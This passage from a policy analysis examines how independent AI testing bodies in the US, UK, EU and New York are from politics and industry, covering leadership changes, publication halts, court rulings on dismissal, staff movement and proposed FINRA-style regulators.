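The average can also rise without much real change in independence. The bill before Congress to establish the US center in statute would raise its score to 0.17, the same as the UK institute's, even if the Commerce Department could still replace the director and block reports.

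The industry scores rank the bodies differently. The US center scores quite well, mainly because companies do not pay for it. But the scores use only two features, which is too few for a real measure, and neither feature covers information, which is probably the main way AI companies could influence all four bodies.

### Legal powers

Powers over companies are separate from independence, so they have their own table.

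| Body | Information from developers | Rules | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | By agreement | None | None |
| UK institute | By agreement | None | None |
| EU AI Office, acting for the Commission | Can demand documents and access to models | Can amend some technical thresholds | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York office | Must receive incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Can make rules to apply the Act | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

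Governor Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that gave the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In January 2026, Hochul had also proposed an office with a wider remit in the same department to oversee the state's AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026).

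The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to share the costs of administering the law. A developer may not operate its most advanced models in the state unless it has paid, so it cannot punish the office by withholding money.

The office will depend on developers more heavily for information. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours and, normally every three months, send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The Act does not provide for the office to test models itself, so if a developer understates a danger in its summary, officials may have little to check it against.

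Outsiders will also find it hard to check the office. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The yearly report, due from 2028, must combine incidents and omit company names, which would make it hard to see whether the office treated one developer more leniently than another.

### The US center in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the US center. He lost the job after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

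The department gave a milder account, thanking Burns and saying it had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. On either account, the government could drop its choice within days without having to give a public reason.

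Burns's past job at Anthropic raised a real conflict of interest, because the center tests the company's models. But the government could have kept him out of Anthropic matters for a time, as federal ethics rules require for many new officials. He had also worked for OpenAI, yet the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. That dispute seems to explain the objection better than a general concern for independence from industry does, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources and the White House may have had other reasons.

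Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while keeping his existing job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

The center lost two directors in about three months, if Burns counts as one. That turnover rate is far above the level that Cukierman and colleagues thought threatened a central bank's independence, but Hanretty and Koop's measure of political vulnerability would count no departures in 2026, because the government had not just changed.

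Turnover can also be a misleading measure of independence. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the UK institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, left for a promotion in its parent department, and that Adam Beaumont, formerly AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis. By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Two changes of leadership in three years is a rate of 0.67 a year, well above the central bank threshold, but the first followed a promotion, which is poor evidence of political punishment.

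### The halt to public reports

The clearest case of political control over the center's work came in June. Administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside government.

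President Trump had signed the order on 2 June. It asked companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack computer systems. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

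Security is a plausible reason for some secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's capabilities might help someone use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The *Journal* linked the halt to such fears. But the government could have removed dangerous details from individual reports. A general halt also withholds low-risk findings, including evidence that a model's safeguards have improved.

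Criticism of the halt crossed party lines. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* called it censorship of a civilian agency with a public mission. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), pointed out that the center had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products by publishing security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By August other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

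ABC News reported that the center had still not resumed publishing its research by early November. The halt evidently did not cover all its output, since NIST was seeking comments on the center's draft testing guidance in December.

The halt is strong evidence of weak political independence, but it does not show that a company captured the center. The reports contain no claim that a developer asked for the halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center just before the halt began. The halt does make industry influence harder to detect, because if the center softened a finding for one company, outsiders would have no published report to compare with other tests.

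The UK AI Security Institute has no more legal right to publish than the US center, but it has continued to release findings. It reported, for example, that two leading Chinese open models were about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. On 30 November its directors published a letter to the prime minister on its website. The two bodies therefore differ in practice less because of publication law than because of what each government has chosen to allow.

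### Closeness to the White House

The White House became more involved in managing the center during the year. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help run it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. In November, the Associated Press wrote that officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.

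Critics fear political interference with the center's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy.

Supporters argue that the change could bring the center more prominence and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be closer to decisions about AI. With a bigger budget, the center could hire more of its own experts and rely less on companies. The change might therefore reduce the center's political independence but give it some independence from industry.

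The American center needs more than its $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. That month the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The additional funding equals about 16 years of the American center's budget.

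The UK institute also offers some support for the view that closeness helps. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 while keeping her job at the institute. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute has had access to the top of government, a large budget and freedom to publish at the same time. However, security incidents involving AI models had raised public concern before the October budget, so Leung's position may have had little to do with the new money.

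*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The institute needs the cooperation of AI companies, while its senior staff help advise a government that is deciding how strictly to regulate them. Its lack of a statutory basis is another weakness, because a future prime minister could easily end its access, its funding or its public reports.

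So far the American center shows the drawbacks of closeness more clearly than the benefits. By 8 November it had no permanent director and no new public evaluations, and its budget was still $10 million. The reporting arrangement was only weeks old, so this is weak evidence about its eventual effect. The supporters would have a good case if the center got a much larger budget and resumed publishing findings that embarrassed leading American companies.

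### Dismissal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A stronger law could give the US center a secure budget or a duty to publish, but it probably could not give the head of an American AI regulator secure tenure. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down the job protection of commissioners at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

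The law had let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Lower courts sided with Slaughter because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same protection.

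On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that case. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
2. The president can answer for how other officials use that power only if he can dismiss them.
3. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will.

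The majority also doubted that protected officials are independent, since they may instead become more obedient to Congress. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention a power of removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which an AI regulator would not share.

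A body that only tests models might be treated differently. The Court left open whether Congress can protect the heads of agencies that exercise no executive power. It said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". The US center does not do this, because companies take part voluntarily. Congress might therefore have to choose between giving an AI body power over companies and protecting its head from the president.

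Even that protection would be uncertain for the US center. Its director ranks below the commerce secretary, and the Court did not say whether the president can directly dismiss officials at that level or how far Congress can protect them. The dissent warned that the ruling also raises doubts about job protections for ordinary civil servants. If courts extended the ruling to them, the president might be able to replace the center's testers as well as its director.

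The change would barely affect an agency's score on an index such as Gilardi's. If an agency's head and board members both had the FTC's kind of protection and then lost it, the score on each dismissal question would fall from 0.67 to 0. Each question makes up only a thirtieth of the total, so the agency's overall score would drop by about 0.04. The loss matters far more than that if a president is willing to use the power to dismiss them.

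The ruling also affects independence from industry, because a company can now ask the president to replace a regulator's leaders. The president can also use this power to remove a regulator who has grown too friendly with a company. Which use of the power is more likely depends on what the president wants from the industry.

Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority. On a commission with members from both parties, a supermajority rule could force the president's party to win over a member of the other party. The rule would work only if the law counted all seats, including vacant ones, since otherwise the president could fire the opposing members and leave his own party with every vote. Needing agreement from both parties might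 also prevent the commission from acting quickly on a dangerous model.

*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it does not limit New York. The state could give the head of its AI office a fixed term and protection from dismissal, but the RAISE Act provides neither.

### The AI Office and its scientific panel

The AI Office is more distant from national politicians than the other three bodies, but it has little independence within the European Commission. It is part of the Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT. Commission officials may not take instructions from national governments or anyone else outside the Commission, but they must follow those of their superiors, who answer to the commissioners. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them.

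The Commission can move the head of the office to another post and retire senior officials early "in the interests of the service". It also decides whether to open a case or impose a fine. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute with a large AI company, or with the US government, could therefore affect enforcement without breaking any rule about the office's independence.

The office also applies the AI Act to companies while promoting the development and use of AI in Europe, and these aims can conflict. If it is strict with a European developer, it may hurt an industry it is also trying to build. The US center has a similar problem because it both tests American companies and defends their interests abroad.

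The AI Act partly addresses the danger of industry influence by adding a scientific panel of outside experts. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must not take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must manage any remaining conflicts. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same conditions.

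These rules are stricter than those for most of the people who test models elsewhere. Outsiders can also check a declaration of interests, whereas they usually cannot see which companies a civil servant has worked for or hopes to join. But the Act does not define independence from a provider in detail. An academic who has never worked for an AI company may still run a laboratory that relies on such companies for grants or computing credits. Excluding everyone with such a tie would remove many of the people who understand the models best.

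The panel is less protected from the Commission than from companies. The Commission chooses up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms, so a member who wants to stay has some reason not to embarrass it. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. This lets outside experts formally raise a danger that officials have missed or would prefer to ignore, but the Commission still decides whether to investigate.

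## Staff movement between AI companies and the bodies that test them

Public information about staff moves at AI safety bodies covers a few senior people and almost none of the researchers who run the tests. The table lists the best-documented cases.

| Person | Role | Came from | Known next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US center, February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic staff | Anthropic |
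| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US center, from April 2024; later senior adviser | OpenAI until 2021, then a research nonprofit | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Director, US center, for four days in April 2026 | Anthropic; earlier OpenAI | Unknown |
| Chris Fall | Director, US center, April to July 2026 | MITRE, a research nonprofit | Unknown |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, UK institute, from April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Founding a research nonprofit |
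| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK institute | OpenAI | Still there, now also vice-chair |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, UK institute | Civil service | Promotion within government |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, UK institute | GCHQ | Unknown |

### The senior staff

Kelly oversaw the US center's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left about two weeks after the change of administration and later joined Anthropic, as The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported. Her move does not show that she favoured Anthropic. One could check whether Anthropic got easier terms than OpenAI, but the center's announcement of the agreements gave too little detail.

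Christiano has moved from AI companies to government and back. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later ran the government's tests of leading models. When he joined the US center in 2024, he left the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). He now sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and on its safety and security committee.

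It is unclear whether he counts as having left the government. The OpenAI Foundation says he is still a senior adviser at the center, while Financial News reported that he had left it but still advised an office in the Commerce Department. Accounts of his new job also differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a member of both the company's and the nonprofit's boards, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

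According to the foundation, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This recusal is broad enough to stop him from favouring OpenAI or marking down its rivals. It also removes one of the government's most experienced testers from testing, while OpenAI gains his help in overseeing its own safeguards.

None of the documented departures from the UK institute was to an AI company. Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving for family reasons and will start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Leung led OpenAI's governance work before she joined the institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). The two senior people the institute appointed in August 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had both advised the government on technology policy, according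 to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

There appears to be no public count of where the EU AI Office's staff worked before joining or after leaving. The European Commission should hold some of this data, because its former officials must report the jobs they take.

### Political officials

Lists of politicians and political advisers who have joined AI companies are much longer, but few of these people ever tested a model. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants to keep such people out of a future Democratic administration, counted 98 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) includes chip makers, consultancies and venture capital firms in that industry.

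OpenAI had hired 22 of these officials and Anthropic 14, according to the group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The newsletter names eight of the 36, from places such as the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the office that subsidised chip factories, and describes none of them as having worked at the US center. Like a count of news reports, the tracker is useful for finding cases but cannot give a rate, and it leaves out the Trump administration.

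OpenAI and Anthropic have also recruited former government officials. Dean Ball, a former adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, joined OpenAI in mid-2026 to lead a team on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that Driscoll was joining too. Anthropic had appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board in February.

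Such hires can still affect a testing body. Michael Kratsios, who heads Ball's old office, now helps run the US center, so a company that knows how that office works may find it easier to influence the center from above. A study of testers' careers would not detect this kind of political pressure.

Britain's closest case is Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce that became the UK institute and was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2025. He joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He initially planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research agency that buys Anthropic's services. A government department had approved this on condition that he stayed out of any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. MPs objected, and five days after starting at Anthropic he announced his resignation from ARIA, according to The Next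 Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody has accused him of anything improper.

### Shares and rates from small numbers

The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists the seven people who led the US center in April 2024. Only Christiano had worked for an AI company, so 14% of the leaders came from industry. If the measure counted only people who had left industry within the previous three years, the share could be zero, depending on which month in 2021 he left OpenAI.

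The UK institute's share was higher, at 40%. Two of the five leaders listed on its *AISI Team* page in March 2025, Irving and Leung, had come from AI companies. A third leader, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, according to the UK government. If that counts as working for the company, the share is 60%.

These figures describe managers. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one of its 2026 job advertisements also mentions former Anthropic staff. Neither source gives the number who came from these companies. Only two or three are identified by name, so the share of testers who used to work at AI companies could be 3% or 60%.

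Of the seven American leaders, Kelly served for one year and later moved to Anthropic. If the other six had all stayed until December 2026, the seven would have worked about 17 staff-years in total. Her exit therefore gives a rough minimum rate of 5.9 exits to AI companies per 100 staff-years, because any earlier departures would reduce the staff-years and raise the rate. Counting Christiano as a second exit raises it to about 12. But with a single exit, the underlying rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 33 per 100 staff-years.

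Staff movement is easier to track among the FDA's drug reviewers, because the records are better. In a 2016 study in *The BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Those 15 were 27% of all the reviewers, slightly below the share of SEC lawyers who left for private law firms.

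One or two of the US center's seven leaders made a comparable move in less than three years, but this doesn't show that AI officials leave for industry much faster than FDA reviewers. The comparison involves only one or two managers and 15 reviewers, and the managers worked through a change of administration that gave them other reasons to leave. Bien and Prasad could study individual reviewers because the FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, usually with the reviewers' names.

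### Why the usual designs do not work yet

Even a complete list of moves would not show whether testers had treated a future employer leniently. The patent study could test for this because its examiners were named and assigned almost at random. AI safety bodies test models in teams, do not usually say who tested what, and have no reason to assign testers at random when one of them knows a kind of danger best.

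The number of evaluations is the harder problem. Suppose testing teams report a serious weakness in 50% of evaluations, but in only 30% when a team member later joins the company. The number of evaluations needed in each group to detect that difference is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

- **p₁** and **p₂** are the two rates, 0.3 and 0.5, and **p̄** is their average, 0.4.
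- **1.96** limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.
- **0.84** gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

The two terms in the square brackets are 1.36 and 0.57. The square of their sum is 3.72, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 93 evaluations in each group, or 186 in all.

If three developers each released four major models a year and one body tested all of them, it would need more than 15 years to reach that total. Half of the evaluations would also have to involve someone who later joined the company. If only a tenth did, the study would need about 520 evaluations, or 43 years of testing. With ten evaluations in each group, a study could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30% against 88%.

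These figures are optimistic because they count each evaluation as separate evidence, although evaluations by the same team tend to be similar. If each team did ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement would rise from 93 to 177 evaluations per group. A researcher cannot solve this by counting the thousands of questions in a single evaluation separately, since the same people chose the questions and wrote up the results for the same model.

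Having two teams test each model would be more efficient, because differences between models would no longer affect the comparison. One team could include people likely to join the developer, and the other could exclude them. If only the second team found a serious weakness in 25% of models, and only the first did in 5%, a study would need about 57 models. That would still take almost five years at 12 models a year, and every developer would have to give both teams access. The teams would also need to swap companies from time to time, in case one of them used tougher methods.

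A researcher would also have to define an adverse finding. A patent examiner grants or refuses an application, but a testing body makes no such decision, and its report might describe a weakness as serious in one sentence and as hard to exploit in the next. Someone would have to grade the reports against a fixed standard without knowing which company had built the model or who had tested it.

### Records that would make measurement possible

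The easiest improvement would be a yearly count of how many technical staff joined from each AI company, left for each one, and left for unknown destinations. For a body with 100 testers, one year of complete figures would distinguish a low exit rate from a high one. Two exits would be consistent with an underlying rate of up to about 7 per 100 staff-years, while 20 exits would imply a rate of at least 12. Publishing three-year totals instead would make individuals harder to identify but would delay any warning.

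Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* shows that this kind of tracing is practical. It followed 27 former US government chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. Such a study depends on knowing who held the job, and Reuters reported that the names of the three US center officials due to move to the White House had not been disclosed.

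A recusal log would record which work an official had to avoid, from what date, and who took it over. For Christiano, the important date is when he and OpenAI began discussing the board seat, because any evaluation of the company's models that he worked on after that would deserve review. The parliamentary committee that objected to Clifford's two jobs has asked for the conflict-of-interest assessments behind the government's approval. If departments routinely published such assessments, MPs could judge the safeguards before an appointee started work.

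To link decisions to careers, researchers also need the evaluators' names, which are the hardest disclosure to justify. Foreign intelligence services could target an evaluator who knows how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and an evaluator named on a damaging report might worry about offending a future employer. Testing bodies could instead give each evaluator a permanent code and let vetted researchers, working in a secure facility, match the codes to later jobs.

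Those researchers would need the drafts and final reports of every evaluation, including unpublished ones. Otherwise they would miss cases where a tester persuaded colleagues to soften or drop a finding. If the British, American and European bodies kept these records in the same form, researchers could combine them and reach a useful sample years sooner, provided they did not count three tests of the same model as three independent results.

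## Designs for an AI regulator independent of the companies

The American debate over regulating advanced AI has produced three main designs. One is a public agency with a legal right to examine models. Another is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that the industry funds and a government agency supervises. The third is a market of private verifiers, which are government-licensed testing firms that compete for AI companies' business.

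| | Public agency | Self-regulatory organisation | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | President or minister picks the head | Industry and independent governors fill the board | Verifiers pick their own leaders; government grants licences |
| Staffing | Civil servants, with special pay if the law allows it | Private employees at market pay | Private employees at market pay |
| Money | Taxes or a levy | Levy | Fees, usually from the company under test |
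| Information | Legal right to demand it | Condition of membership | Contract, or condition of the licence |
| Publication | Statute can require it | Statute or supervisor can require it | Licence can require it |

### A public agency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency like the FAA that could block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies and qualified outsiders would test models too, but governments would keep authority over the requirements.

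This design is strongest on information, because testers with a legal right of access do not depend on a company's goodwill. Its weak point is appointments, because since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss the head of any such agency at will. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis treats this as close to fatal, since each leading proposal ultimately depends on an official whom the president can fire. This seriously threatens political independence, but a statute could still limit the damage. If the law had required the US center to publish its findings, the White House could not have stopped the reports in June just by giving an instruction.

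Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public agency every advantage he sees in a self-regulatory organisation, including freedom from the civil service pay scale, a levy on industry and faster rulemaking. He objects that Congress has never given one agency all of them. It has granted some separately. The SEC can pay above the ordinary scale, and company fees pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, but neither agency pays salaries near $1 million. A hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, ten times the US center's budget but only slightly more than the UK institute's. The UK institute has hired more than 100 technical staff without matching industry pay, so a public agency may not need to match it.

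### FINRA and the plans based on it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which must belong to it and fund it. It writes rules, inspects members and punishes violators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

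Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI on 14 July 2026. Developers would fund it and at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, whatever its country of origin, would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent, with Turing Award winners among its members, and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

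His proposal followed weeks of improvised federal action. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. A more predictable regulator therefore appealed to companies for reasons unrelated to its independence. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful.

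Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan (also published in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test. By September, Gadinis was describing a Treasury version of the plan, in which the regulator would report to a Treasury official instead.

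The Bessent plan would give Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards, alongside AI companies. Banks are customers of AI companies and potential victims of AI-assisted hacking, so they have good reason to want strict cybersecurity tests, but less reason to press for strict tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What Trump said, and where the plans stand

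On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In the posts quoted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), he rejects new controls but does not mention an AI agency. Gadinis's claim that Trump explained why an agency cannot work is an interpretation.

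Five days later Trump said he was creating an "AI Force" under an AI czar (Chen, *Now Trump says he's creating an AI Force*, 2026). At the end of September he hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press wrote that the accord would in effect let the industry police itself (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

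Clayton now leads the task force, which has been renamed the Super Intelligence Force and reports to Trump and Wiles. Bessent is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Six developers are party to the accord, and Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). He used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he has experience of supervising FINRA.

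*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies first sought federal oversight, then began planning their own standards body based on FINRA.

The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That deadline falls in February 2027. As of early December, there appeared to be no public announcement that Clayton had approved a self-regulatory organisation, so Hassabis's hope of having one running by the end of the year looked unlikely to be met.

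An organisation based only on the accord would be weaker than FINRA, because companies could leave it and its rules would not bind anyone outside it. Thomas thinks the president could start a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act and encourage companies to join by making compliance a condition of federal contracts. But he argues that only a statute could make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

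### Who sits on the board

Most plans for an AI version of FINRA include little about governance. Thomas's blueprint is the most detailed. It would require developers to join if they have a model trained with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The supervising agency would control this threshold, because existing members could otherwise use it to burden or exclude competitors. Developers would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor.

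FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A majority is 12 votes, so if the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, mention concerns about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift. At FINRA, two such members could be enough to give industry a majority. With 15 public and seven industry governors, industry would need five public votes. A larger independent majority would therefore be much better protection than the narrow one Thomas recommends.

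FINRA defines a public governor as someone with no material business relationship with a member firm. An AI regulator using this definition would need to decide whether it rules out an investor with shares in a company that owns part of an AI developer.

Thomas would require each new independent governor to win the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. A committee with an independent majority would nominate the candidates, and the supervising agency could veto them. The double vote is meant to select governors whom both sides respect, and it stops companies from installing a friend. But on a board like FINRA's, it would let five of the ten industry governors block any candidate they expected to be strict.

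Blocking could also give industry a majority on the board. If three of the 12 independent governors left and the industry governors refused every replacement, industry governors would outnumber independent ones ten to nine. Congress could prevent this by letting governors stay until the board agreed on a successor. It could also limit governors to one term, since an independent governor who needed industry votes for a second term would have a reason to please companies during the first.

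Thomas argues that the president could not remove the members of a private board. But private status did not fully protect the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints them, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss them at will. Thomas's board would choose its own members, which should make it harder for a court to treat them as government officials. But an agency under the president's control would approve the board's rules and budget and could reject its candidates. The design would therefore protect individual governors from dismissal much better than it would protect the organisation from political pressure.

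On Gilardi's index, an agency whose own board chooses its head gets the best possible score for appointments. But this arrangement can reduce independence from industry if companies hold nearly half the board seats.

### A levy on computing

Thomas proposes funding the organisation with a levy on companies that provide computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their machines, so no single developer would pay a large share directly.

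Suppose an AI regulator needs $200 million a year. If three developers funded it in proportion to their shares of combined revenue, and those shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, the largest would pay $100 million. If the money came from a levy on $400 billion of computing, the rate would be 0.05%, and a developer that used $40 billion of computing would bear at most $20 million. The developer could not withhold that money after an unwelcome finding by the regulator without giving up the computing.

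However, the largest computing providers have their own stake in AI development. Google sells computing and develops leading models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A levy only on sales to outside customers would also miss the computing that Google uses for its own models, so the law would have to cover the computing a company uses in its own data centres.

Thomas wants the statute to set a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing. A permanent minimum would avoid the five-year renewals that give drug companies leverage over the FDA's fees. The supervising agency could still keep the budget low within those limits.

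Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would limit industry funding more strictly. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Under their plan, companies would pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. A single multiyear agreement would cover a company's payments and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. The plan protects independence better than a pooled levy, but it needs a neutral donor or Congress to agree to pay for the standards.

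### Rules, inspections and published results

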